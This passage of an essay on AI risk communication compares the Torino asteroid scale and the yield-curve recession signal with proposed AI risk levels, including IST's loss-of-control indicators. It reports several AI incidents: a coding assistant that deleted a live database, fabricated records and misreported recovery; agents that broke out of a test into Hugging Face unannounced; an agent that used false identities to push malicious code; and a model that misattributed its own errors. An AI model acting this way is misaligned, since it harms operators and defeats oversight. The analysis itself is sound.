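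| 5, 6, 7 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation (5) or global catastrophe (6 and 7) | Astronomers urgently, and perhaps governments with contingency plans |
| 8, 9, 10 | Red | A certain collision, with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) effects | Not stated |

Larger objects reach a given level at a lower probability. In 2025, an asteroid about a hundred metres across reached level 1 with a 0.012 percent chance of impact. Anything under 20 metres stays at 0 even if it is certain to hit.

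*2024 YR4* (2026), a paper about old telescope images of an asteroid, calls the scale "semi-arbitrary". That is fair, because physics doesn't determine that officials should start paying attention at 1 percent. But Binzel set the thresholds in advance for every asteroid, so nobody has to rate a new one by feel. The Bulletin's board has to make that kind of judgment every year, and the officials who ran the colour-coded American terrorism alerts had no such thresholds to apply.

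Astronomers still have to use some judgement. They decide which observations to trust, and they often estimate an asteroid's size from its brightness, which also depends on how reflective its surface is. But these questions are narrow, and another astronomer with the same data can work through them independently.

The level doesn't depend on how soon the impact would be. An asteroid with a 2 percent chance of destroying a city gets a 3 whether the impact would come in 2032 or 2100. Officials therefore need the date as well as the level.

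### The 2005 change of wording

Binzel wanted the scale to reassure people, but critics said it was frightening them. In Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*, Donald Yeomans, who ran NASA's asteroid programme, said the public saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw it the next. He thought this had damaged the programme's credibility.

Astronomers responded by rewriting the descriptions without changing the calculations. MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* reported the revision in April 2005. Objects at levels 2 to 4, previously described as "meriting concern", were now described as "meriting attention by astronomers". The new descriptions of levels 1 to 4 also said that more observations would probably bring the level down to 0.

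Changing only the words was a good decision. Raising the threshold for level 3 would have made the scale less alarming by giving people less information. The astronomers had also considered keeping possible collisions secret until they were sure, but Binzel's working group decided overwhelmingly to publish information as soon as it had it.

An asteroid's level can change quickly. In December 2004, Apophis reached level 4, still the highest any asteroid has reached, with an almost 3 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. Within days, astronomers found it in archived images taken three months before its discovery, which allowed them to rule out that impact.

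### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Twenty years later, a slightly higher probability lasted much longer. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, gives the history day by day:

| Date | Chance of impact in 2032, by NASA's estimate | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | 0 |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | 1 |
| 28 January | 1.2% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 |
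| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 |

A survey telescope in Chile found the asteroid on 27 December, two days after it had passed the Earth. Three centres, one at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and one in Italy called NEODyS, calculate impact chances independently. All three found a small chance of a collision on 22 December 2032. Their estimates were within 20 percent of each other, but the difference put the asteroid at level 1 in Europe and level 0 at NASA. NASA raised it to level 1 a few days later, after more observations.

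A disagreement like that would be hard to resolve on the Doomsday Clock, but here anyone could see that two similar numbers had fallen on either side of a threshold. In late January, by contrast, NASA estimated 0.5 percent and ESA 0.99 percent, but both estimates put the asteroid at level 1. Because levels can exaggerate small differences and hide large ones, it helps that the centres also publish their percentages.

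By 28 January all three centres agreed that the chance of impact had passed 1 percent, which moved the asteroid straight from level 1 to level 3. Officials had agreed years earlier on what should follow. NASA's rules required it to notify other American agencies, including the emergency managers at FEMA, and it told them by email, "This is not an exercise." The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, had promised to issue a warning whenever an object larger than 10 metres had more than a 1 percent chance of impact. It issued its first real warning on 29 January, and the United Nations passed it on to member states the next day.

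The same 1 percent line allowed a second group, which advises on space missions, to start planning how to deflect the asteroid. The group met on 5 February and decided to wait until the asteroid faded from view in April or May, because astronomers would know much more by then and the delay would do little harm. So the line automatically triggered small steps, such as emails and more telescope time, but people still had to decide whether to start planning a deflection.

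*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how observations continued as the asteroid became fainter. Telescopes with mirrors about two metres wide followed it up to its peak. A full moon then stopped all observations for about a week, and afterwards only larger telescopes could see it. Their measurements in the second half of February lowered the estimated chance of impact. On 24 February, NASA told the public that the asteroid had no significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next century (*Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025).

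### Why the chance rose first

Newspapers kept asking NASA and ESA why the number was changing. The asteroid's path had not changed, but astronomers were learning more about it.

Suppose the astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross a line 1.3 million kilometres long, and that every point on the line is equally likely. If the Earth, which is about 13,000 kilometres wide, is on that line, it covers 1 percent of it, so the chance of an impact is 1 percent. New observations then rule out half of the line. If the Earth is in the remaining half, it covers 2 percent of it, so the chance doubles. If further observations halve the line again and the Earth is still on it, the chance is 4 percent. If observations rule out the part of the line where the Earth is, the chance drops to zero.

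If a hundred asteroids each start at 1 percent, about 50 will be at 2 percent and 50 at zero after the first round. After the second, 25 will be at 4 percent and 75 at zero. A rise to 4 percent is therefore quite common, but only one of the hundred will hit, so almost every asteroid that reaches 4 percent later falls to zero. In reality, uncertainty is greater in some directions and some positions are more likely than others, but the reasoning is the same.

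The example also shows why extrapolating the trend is a mistake. After an asteroid's estimated chance of impact has gone from 1 to 2 to 4 percent, the next round of observations is as likely to bring it to zero as to 8 percent. If astronomers already had evidence for a higher chance, they should have raised their estimate. This objection is stronger than the one to extrapolating the AI Safety Clock, whose minutes have no agreed meaning, because it applies even when the meaning of the numbers is clear.

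NASA's experts expected a rise. In January Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, thought the chance of impact would probably reach 1 percent in late February or early March. It did so a month early. His colleague Paul Chodas said it might reach 4 or 5 percent, and hoped it would then drop to zero.

The chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon also rose and then disappeared. It went from 1.7 percent in February 2025 to 4.3 percent in June, as the Earth became safe. According to *2024 YR4*, there was no practical chance of further observations until 2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid sooner. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that the asteroid would miss the Moon.

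A Torino level therefore reflects what astronomers know as well as what an asteroid might do. The radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico collapsed in 2020. Lance Benner, a radar astronomer, told Borzych that a working Arecibo would have had a reasonable chance of keeping 2024 YR4 from ever reaching level 3. Without the level 3 rating, most people would never have heard of the asteroid, though its path would have been the same.

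New telescopes should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as existing telescopes do. Two or three asteroids a year now reach level 1, and some experts expect that to rise to one a month. The danger from asteroids will not have increased, so the number of alerts would be a poor measure of it. A count of AI incidents has the same weakness, since it can rise when companies start to look harder for them.

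### How people took the news

ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1 percent chance of impact was also a 99 percent chance of a miss. Borzych looked at about 70 major articles and judged the coverage mostly accurate. The worst error he describes began with an amateur's map of the places the asteroid might hit. A newspaper's redrawn version added several countries, and smaller papers copied the mistake. NASA had refused to publish such a map because it would leave out all the paths on which the asteroid missed the Earth.

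Borzych calls the episode a public relations success overall. But this was NASA's own review, and it examined what journalists wrote, not what their readers believed or felt. The difficulty of deflecting 2024 YR4 also got little attention. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses*, Patrick Michel, who leads an ESA mission on asteroid deflection, said that deflecting it in time would have been possible but would have left no room for error. He said scientists "didn't really say" this to the public because they were fairly sure the risk would go away.

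They turned out to be right, but they took a risk. The scale showed officials how likely the impact was and how much damage it might do, but not whether anyone could stop it. An official who learned that only in May, with the chance still at 3 percent, would have had good reason to be angry.

### Two Torino scales for AI

Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) made the first attempt to extend the idea to every danger that might end humanity. Their paper, *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, gave each danger one of six colours according to its chance of causing human extinction in the next hundred years. Asteroids were green, with a chance of at most 0.001 percent, supervolcanoes were yellow, nuclear war was orange, and AI was red, which stood for 10 to 100 percent. Purple meant that extinction might be imminent.

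Each colour also had a matching level of prevention, taken from a list by two other researchers. Green called for minor tax incentives, yellow for something like a carbon tax, and orange for projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Nobody knew the probability for AI, so Turchin and Denkenberger suggested that experts who know how much prevention a danger needs could use that to choose its colour. They argued that the exact probability rarely matters, because people would respond in much the same way to an asteroid with a 5 percent chance of hitting as to one with a 25 percent chance.

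That is often true, but not always. The testing rule in the earlier example was worth its cost only if the chance of an AI disaster was above 8 percent, so estimates of 5 and 25 percent would have led to opposite decisions. A more serious problem is that an official wants to use the colour to decide how much prevention to pay for. If experts chose red because they thought AI needed drastic measures, the official can't use red as evidence that it does. People also disagree about the right measures for AI at least as much as about the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, think that restricting AI development would probably make things worse.

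The preventive measures for red are also an odd fit for AI, since they are rationing, population control and strict regulation, and only regulation has much to do with software. A second table in the same paper, which also considers the size of the catastrophe, puts AI with the wrong goals at 1 to 10 percent, below the range for red. Readers can't easily tell whether AI is red because disaster is likely or because it would be so large.

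Tommaso Dorigo, a particle physicist, stayed closer to the original. In an article for Science 2.0, he proposed rating each AI threat from 0 to 10 by its likelihood and its severity. He listed seven threats, from stock market disruption to a superintelligent AI with goals of its own. His rule gives any threat to humanity's existence a 10 if its likelihood is above 0.01 percent, and a 9 if it is lower.

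This rule makes the top of the scale almost useless for tracking a danger. A 10 on the Torino Scale means that a global catastrophe is certain, while a 10 on Dorigo's covers any chance from one in ten thousand to certainty. If researchers reduced the risk posed by superintelligence from 50 percent to 1 percent, the rating would stay at 10, and no discovery about the danger's likelihood could bring it below 9.

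Dorigo called his likelihoods "totally arbitrary" and said nobody should use the ratings to allocate resources. He hoped people would argue about the numbers and so think harder about the threats, which is a reasonable use of the ratings.

### Seven warning signs and six levels

IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) sets levels according to what AI systems have already done, rather than by estimating how likely a disaster is. It defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system has gone beyond its authorised limits and its operators can no longer prevent, contain or undo the results.

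Their method comes from Cold War intelligence. Analysts listed what an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving troops or preparing missiles, and then watched for it. An item on the list is an "indicator", and evidence that it is happening is an "indication". Writing the list first makes an unwelcome sign harder to explain away.

IST drew up its list of seven indicators after four closed meetings in 2025 with people from AI companies, universities and research groups. *Scheming* is when an AI secretly pursues its own goals while seeming to follow its operators'. *Deception* is giving people false beliefs by lying or leaving out important facts. *Manipulation* includes exploiting vulnerable users and working with other AI systems to get around human control. *Self-preserving behaviour* is trying to avoid shutdown or correction, and *unauthorised resource acquisition* is taking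 access, data or permissions the AI was not given. *Goal misgeneralisation* is when an AI learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere, as when a chatbot learns to please users by always agreeing with them. *Model and behaviour drift* is a gradual loss of safe behaviour after release.

The levels depend on where these signs appear and how often. "Production" here means real use, as opposed to research:

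| Level | Name | Conditions, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications anywhere, even in research |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator; and/or sporadic behaviour in real use |
| 3 | High | Multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or signs that are becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
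| 4 | Severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Emergency | Control has fundamentally failed, corrections don't work and there is harm at scale; and/or an AI pursues the wrong goals with effects that cascade through connected systems |

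Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, which they consider outside the scope of their research. But their evidence rules out the two lowest levels. They write that all seven indicators have appeared across experiments, academic research and production, and they describe one production incident in detail.

In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told the operator that the data could not be restored. IST counts this as deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming.

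That makes three indicators in a single case, which is one of the conditions for level 4. The fake records look like strategic concealment and the lost data like measurable harm, so the incident arguably meets all of the first four conditions except "widespread production incidents". This one database deletion was enough to put AI at the second-highest level in 2025 if any one condition is sufficient, but not if all of them are necessary.

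The full text doesn't settle which reading is right. Semicolons separate the first four conditions for level 4, with no "and" or "or" between them, and an "and/or" comes before the fifth. The wording is clearer at level 5, where the first part has an explicit "and", and at level 2, where isolated incidents and research findings are explicit alternatives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* web page, which summarises the report, doesn't resolve the ambiguity because it leaves out the fifth condition and the "and/or". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the database incident seemingly minor and quickly contained, so they probably didn't mean it to put the world at "severe", but a reader has to guess this from their tone.

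Counting indicators is also less strict than it sounds, because one act can meet several of them. For example, an AI that hides a mistake to avoid being switched off has deceived people, protected itself and perhaps schemed.

### Two readings of one break-out

The attack on Hugging Face that came to light in July 2026 is harder to classify. In that attack, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test together, and none alerted a human. Two careful readers of the same account could place it several levels apart.

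They might first disagree about whether it was a production incident. The agents were in a test and no customer was using them, so a strict reader could call it a controlled evaluation that went wrong and choose level 1. Someone who interprets the term more broadly would reply that Hugging Face was not part of the test and its computers were in real use.

Both readers would find at least two indicators. The agents took access they had not been given, and IST's definition of manipulation covers AI systems that work together to escape security controls. Two indicators in the same system is a condition for level 3, and IST doesn't state that the system must be in production. The strict reader's level 1 case may therefore also be a level 3 case, and IST gives no rule for choosing between the two levels.

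A third indicator, deception, would meet a condition for level 4. Whether it was present depends on how the agents' silence is interpreted. Deception includes the strategic omission of important information, so someone who reads the criteria broadly would count the silence. A stricter reader would want evidence that the agents had considered telling someone and decided not to. Any such evidence would be in the company's own records.

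"Widespread" is no easier to apply, because IST doesn't say how many incidents would qualify or over what period. This was one break-out, but it involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI and Google both disclosed other break-ins in the same year. A few incidents at two companies could seem widespread compared with a time when there were none, but rare compared with the enormous number of tasks that AI agents complete every day.

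"Measurable harm" could cover almost any attack, because investigating one takes staff time, which costs money. Someone reading the term broadly would count a loss of a few thousand dollars, while someone reading it strictly might look for injuries or a large published loss. The Torino Scale avoids this disagreement by setting a minimum size, which excludes objects that would do little damage.

The text allows both readings, so a broader reader can find support for every condition of level 4 while a strict reader stays at level 1 or 2. Level 5 is harder to defend because it requires either harm on the scale of whole economies or failures that spread through connected systems.

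The two scales may not rate the same kind of thing. A Torino level applies to one asteroid. IST cites as models both Britain's terrorism levels, which describe a whole country, and an American scale for individual cyberattacks. Its own conditions likewise cover both single incidents ("three or more indicators in a single case") and the state of the world ("widespread production incidents").

If the level describes the world, it may also never be able to fall. An asteroid's rating returns to 0 when new observations rule out a collision, but a past AI incident stays on the record. Without a time limit on which incidents count, ten years with no new ones would not bring the level down from 3. Level 0 is already impossible, since it requires that researchers have never seen any of the signs.

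IST could fix much of this without new science. It could set a minimum loss for "measurable harm", count only incidents from the past twelve months, and say how many conditions each level requires. It could also publish the level that each of its examples would justify, so that readers could compare new incidents with old ones. Officials would also need to know what to do at each level. IST says the levels should set thresholds for a stronger response, but has left the concrete measures to later publications.

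### What astronomers have that AI researchers lack

With better definitions, outsiders could check whether IST had applied its levels correctly, but not whether the levels are related to the chance of losing control of AI. Astronomers can check both their levels and the probabilities behind them, for three reasons.

Observatories send their measurements of an asteroid's position to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which publishes them. At least 63 telescopes and other instruments contributed more than 500 observations of 2024 YR4, and one of the first came from an amateur in Japan whose telescope had a 26-centimetre mirror. The three centres that calculated the asteroid's impact odds gave less weight to measurements without error estimates and excluded some that relied on outdated star catalogues. By contrast, when an AI system breaks out, the records usually belong to the company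 that runs it, which decides how much to publish and when.

Astronomers also have a theory that everyone accepts for how gravity determines an asteroid's path. An orbit that predicts a possible collision in 2032 also predicts where the asteroid will be tomorrow night. If a telescope finds it somewhere else, astronomers know the orbit is wrong without waiting seven years. This check matters more than the record of past alerts, because only two asteroids have ever reached level 3 or higher, and two misses are too few to show whether a 3 percent chance was really 3 percent. No comparable theory connects a deleted database or an escaped agent to the chance that people will permanently lose control of AI.

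Finally, the impact was predicted for 22 December 2032, but loss of control has no predicted date. IST expects it to come gradually, if at all, so people might disagree about whether it had already happened.

A law could provide the shared data, though not the theory or the date. It could require AI companies to give the records of any break-out to two or three independent groups, each of which would publish its own level and its reasons. The groups would sometimes disagree, as the asteroid centres did in December 2024, but outsiders could then see which fact or definition caused the disagreement.

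## Alarms from disagreement: the yield curve and AI test results

The disagreement between two centres over 2024 YR4 was a small nuisance to the astronomers tracking it, and more observations soon cleared it up. Bond investors treat an inverted yield curve, in which short-term interest rates are higher than long-term ones, as a warning in itself. Of the warnings based on two measures diverging, it is probably the one finance ministers and central bankers know best.

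### Short rates and long rates

The US government borrows for periods from a few weeks to 30 years. Its three-month loans are called Treasury bills and its ten-year loans Treasury notes. The yield is the yearly return a lender gets, and the yield curve is a chart of yields against the length of the loan. The curve normally slopes upward because lenders want a higher return for tying up their money for longer. *Predicting Recessions Using the Yield Curve*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, describes an inversion as a time when long-term rates fall below short-term ones.

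The two rates usually rise and fall together, with the long one on top. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, largely controls the short one. The long one depends on where investors think short rates are going:

long-term yield = average short-term rate that investors expect over the life of the loan + term premium

The term premium is the extra return investors get for lending for longer. Suppose the one-year rate is 5 percent today, investors expect it to be 3 percent next year, and the premium is 0.2 points. A two-year loan then yields about 4.2 percent, less than the one-year loan, so the curve has inverted. Investors often expect lower rates because they expect a slump and think the Fed will respond by cutting rates. An inversion therefore partly reflects a recession forecast by investors, who lose money if they are wrong.

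An inverted yield curve may also help to cause a recession. Phillips (2026) explains in *Why the Treasury yield curve is important* that banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so the gap between the two rates is roughly their profit margin. When the gap disappears, banks have less reason to lend, and businesses that depend on credit cut back.

Long-term interest rates can be three percentage points above short-term rates in a healthy economy, while a gap of zero is a bad sign. This makes the yield curve an odd divergence alarm, because the warning is a departure from the usual gap rather than a large gap. Someone who knew only the size of the gap, and not what was normal, would read it backwards.

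### Eight recessions, then none

According to Phillips, the three-month yield rose above the ten-year yield eight times between 1969 and 2020, and a recession followed each time.

The eighth success was mostly luck. The curve inverted from May to early October 2019, but the pandemic caused the recession that began in February 2020, and no bond investor could have foreseen that the previous May. Excluding that case, the record is seven out of seven. Laplace's formula, which produced the 1.4 percent yearly risk of nuclear war, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, so it gives 8/9, or an 89 percent chance that a recession would follow the next inversion.

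The next inversion began in November 2022, as the Fed quickly raised short-term rates to bring down post-pandemic inflation. The curve stayed inverted until 2025, and no recession followed. With seven successes in eight trials, the formula gives 8/10, or 80 percent. One failure should lower trust in the signal but not destroy it, provided the economy still works much as it did before.

In September 2026, two measures of the yield curve were moving in opposite directions. The ten-year yield was about 0.2 percentage points above the two-year yield, and that gap was shrinking. It was about a full point above the three-month yield, and that gap was growing. On 1 December, 24/7 Wall St.'s *10Y-2Y Treasury Spread Narrows to +19 Basis Points, Raising Recession Signal Risk* (2026) put the first gap at 0.19 points and warned that a further fall would restart the recession debate. Phillips had read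 the same narrowing as good news. On that view, the two-year yield had risen because investors expected a strong economy to keep the Fed's rates high for the next couple of years.

The yield curve can therefore look worrying or reassuring to an official, depending on which two rates an adviser picks. Even advisers who pick the same two rates may interpret them differently. The three-month version has the better record, but both versions gave the false alarm for 2024.

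### One percentage from one gap

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York turns the gap into a percentage. As FXStreet's *Recession Probability Charts* (2019) describes, its model uses monthly averages of the ten-year and three-month yields. The spread is the first minus the second, in percentage points:

chance of a recession twelve months from now = Φ(−0.5333 − 0.6330 × spread)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number, so it converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Economists call this kind of equation a probit model and choose its two constants to fit past recessions as closely as possible.

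In June 2019 the ten-year yield averaged about 0.15 points less than the three-month yield. The sum in brackets is −0.5333 + 0.095, or about −0.438, and 33 percent of a bell curve lies below that point. This matches the 33 percent that FXStreet reported in July 2019. Other spreads give these results:

| Spread, in percentage points | Roughly when | Chance of recession a year later |
|---|---|---|
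| +1.0 | September 2026 | 12% |
| 0 | The moment of inversion | 30% |
| −0.15 | June 2019 | 33% |
| −1.7 | May 2023 | 71% |

The equation's estimate of the chance of recession does not jump when the spread reaches zero, though journalists treat inversion as a threshold. The chance was already 30 percent at that point and rose only to 33 percent as the curve inverted slightly. A minister who read that the curve had inverted, and that recessions always follow, would have been much more alarmed than one who read that the chance of recession was one in three.

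The percentage is also easier to test than most warnings about AI. If a sceptic had put the chance of a recession in May 2024 at 15 percent, against the model's 71 percent, the fact that there was no recession would favour the sceptic's forecast by about 3 to 1 (85 percent to 29 percent). A decade without an AI catastrophe would favour a 1 percent forecast over a 10 percent forecast by only 1.1 to 1.

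But the choice of rates and past data changes the result considerably. The AI company K-Dense fitted its own versions of the model and applied them to December 2023. The version using the three-month rate, with a spread of −1.22, gave a 66.8 percent chance of recession a year later, while the version using the two-year rate gave 32.9 percent. The New York Fed's equation gives 59 percent for the same spread of −1.22.

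Refitting a model with recent data can change which past recessions it catches. In *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024*, Chinn (2026) fitted a model to data from 1960 to 2018, using the spread and the short-term rate as predictors, and counted any probability above 33 percent as a warning. The model caught every recession in that period but gave a false alarm for 2024. When refitted to all the data up to 2026, it still gave the false alarm and missed the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2007.

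### Why 2024 had no recession

Economists have offered at least five explanations for the false alarm. Chinn (2026), in *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession*, describes how he and Laurent Ferrara tested most of them. The "fit" in the table runs from 0, for a model that explains nothing, to 1:

| Explanation | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| The economy has changed since 2020 | The spread alone has a fit of 0.33 before 2020 but 0.26 with later years included |
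| The term premium has changed, so the curve can invert without investors expecting a slump | Adding an estimate of the premium hardly helps |
| The model ignores expected unemployment | Adding it brings the 2024 probability below 40 percent, but the model then misses the 2008–09 recession |
| The model ignores how much of their income borrowers spend on debt | Adding the debt burden raises the fit to 0.57 and removes the false alarm |
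| Bad luck | No test can rule this out, since even a 71 percent forecast should fail 29 percent of the time |

The debt explanation makes sense because high interest rates hurt most when households and companies already spend a lot on repayments. It also fits Germany, where the yield curve was a good guide to recessions before 2020 but became less reliable afterwards.

Looking for a missing variable after a forecast has failed is risky, because with so few recessions some variable will usually fit. Two facts support the debt burden. Other economists had proposed it by 2020, before the false alarm. And when Chinn and Ferrara used only data from before 2020, their model still predicted the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2008 and none in 2024. Three recessions are still a small sample, and a better test will come the next time the curve inverts while debts are high.

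Outsiders could do this work because the interest rates and recession dates are public. But the analysis appeared in October 2026, nearly four years after the curve inverted, so a finance minister in 2023 had to decide how much money to set aside for a recession without knowing which explanation was right.

### Equal on the index, 17 points apart by hand

Measures of AI can disagree in the same way. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many standard AI tests (benchmarks) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly tied at the top. Epoch also gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 82 percent on these tasks. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of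 an employee on any task.

An official who hears that the two measures disagree can't act on that without knowing what each one covers. The index combines tests whose answers are mostly easy to mark. The hand-marked tasks include designing graphics and planning research, and the percentage is the share of items on a marking list that the model got right. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65 percent doesn't mean a model is 65 percent of the way to replacing an employee, since it may have got the easy items. A manager would have rejected or sent back the model's work on every task.

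The official also needs to know whether the measures normally agree. In October 2026, earlier versions of the two models both averaged 65 percent by hand. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164 on the index. So the measures had agreed fairly well, but this is only one earlier comparison, while the yield curve has a record of half a century. Index scores also shift by small amounts. Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*.

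There are at least three reasons why the measures might have parted:

| Possible reason | What an official might do | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks flatter GPT-6.2 Astra | Stop using benchmark scores to decide which models need extra checks | Astra falls behind on new questions that neither model could have seen |
| The models have different strengths | Assess each model separately for hacking, biology and office work | Each model leads in the same subjects on several unrelated tests |
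| Epoch's hand-marked sample is too small | Treat the models as equals for now | The gap shrinks when outsiders mark more tasks without knowing which model did them |

The first explanation is plausible because companies sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks, as Hong and colleagues note. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a wider "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real use. BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* gives two of its causes: test questions that leak into the training data and tests that cover too few kinds of task. Neither cause explains why the gap would be larger for one leading model than for another. To explain that, an official would need evidence that OpenAI had trained its model more closely to the tests than Anthropic had, and nobody has published any.

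There is better evidence that the models have different strengths. When Lee split the index by subject, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with a record 170 but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Two models can have similar totals for different reasons, like the invented countries that both averaged 5. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but also found it bad at software engineering. Its overall ranking is the reverse of Epoch's hand-marked one, so results on "real work" evidently depend on whose work is tested.

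The small sample is a serious problem. The October round had only 11 tasks, so if each counts equally, getting full marks instead of none on two of them adds 18 points to a model's score, which is more than the whole gap. The marking also reflects Epoch's preferences. Fable 5.1 lost credit in October for a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer had made a simple one, and another employer might have minded less.

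Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. That makes sense if the aim is to find what AI still can't do. But if Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models pass, the average could stay at 65 percent for years while AI takes over more and more office work.

More hand-marked work would help settle the matter. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's model also scored higher in Epoch's hand marking, but the two models Epoch compared in November are newer than these.

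### Which result should worry an official more

Which results matter more depends on the danger. For a labour minister, the hand-marked results matter more and Fable's 82 percent is the more worrying number, because employers will replace people only with a model that does acceptable work.

An official who deals with cyberattacks might worry equally about both models. An attacker can let a model fail a hundred times and use the one attempt that works, so a model with the skills can be dangerous even if its average work is poor. A separate score for hacking would suit this official better than the index, which combines mathematics with everything else.

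When judging the risk of accidents, the kind of mistake an AI makes matters more than its average score. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own settings had caused them. A regulator who plans to let AI systems run safety tests should be more alarmed by that mistake than by a low score in graphic design.

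To interpret a disagreement between measures, an official needs to know six things: what each measure covers, whether they usually agree, why they might now disagree, which explanation is worse for the danger in question, what evidence would decide between the explanations, and what to do in the meantime. To understand "The Doomsday Clock has moved from 89 seconds to 85", the official needs to know only that midnight is bad and that the hand is closer to it. The clock is much quicker to explain, but an official who wanted to spend money because of that four-second change would soon have to ask most of the same questions, and the Bulletin has not published the answers.

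### Who should explain the gap

The people who produce a measure usually understand it best, but they also have a stake in it. Epoch built the index, chose the tasks and graded them. An AI company knows far more than Epoch about how it trained its model, and has more to lose from a bad result.

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, has proposed an AI risks council that would meet every week in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026). Technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign models. They would then ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was for what they saw, and what the government should do now if it was true.

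Each meeting would produce a classified assessment listing the most plausible scenarios, the evidence for and against each, the gaps in the council's knowledge and steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more tests, call an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks this needs no new agency or law. Her old agency ran a similar partnership on cyberattacks, and competing companies shared information through it.

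Her main examples are the AI break-ins of 2026. OpenAI's agents carried out more than 17,000 actions inside Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took several days to realise that the agents were its own. In a separate case, an Anthropic agent used false identities to try to get a person to run malicious code. Hugging Face could see an attack and OpenAI could see its test, so people from the two companies might have made the connection sooner if they had met, though a weekly meeting could easily have come too late.

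Making one person responsible is the best part of the plan. Before the attacks of September 2001, an FBI memo warned about flight students in Arizona, and other officials knew that two members of Al Qaeda had entered the country. Nobody had the job of putting these facts together and deciding what to do. A named official who receives a list of competing explanations can't later use the disagreement between the measures as an excuse.

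Easterly's history is less convincing as evidence that such warnings deserve action. She also cites the engineers who worried about the space shuttle Challenger and the studies that predicted a large tsunami at Fukushima. People remember all of these warnings because disasters followed. The yield curve was also a clear warning in 2023, but no recession followed. To know how often a council should act, one would have to count the warnings that came to nothing, which official inquiries rarely examine.

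Easterly wants the council to ask for the most dangerous plausible explanation, which makes this harder. People who meet every week to find one will find one every week, and the White House official may stop reading. She also asks for evidence against each scenario, which should help. It would help more if the council gave each scenario a probability and checked a year later how many had come true.

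The companies' representatives would often be explaining their own failures or a rival's, so independent testers should also have seats. And because the assessments would be secret, outsiders could not find out why a warning had failed, as Chinn and Ferrara did. Some secrecy is unavoidable when the subject is how to break into computers, but the government could release most of the assessments after a few years.

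The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is slower and public. In it, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) review the evidence with a team of more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the experts had full control of the text. This protects them from the suspicion of political influence that damaged the colour-coded American terrorism alerts.

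The yearly report gives no overall risk level. Where experts disagree, such as on how likely people are to lose control of AI, it describes the different views in prose. This is honest and doesn't hide a minority behind an average. But a minister who reads that some experts find a danger implausible and others find it likely can't tell whether the group is split 50 to 50 or 95 to 5. A description of two views also doesn't show what evidence would change either side's mind. And a yearly report can't help much with a gap between two test results that appeared last week, because the models may be out of date before the next edition.

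### Three ways to print a disagreement

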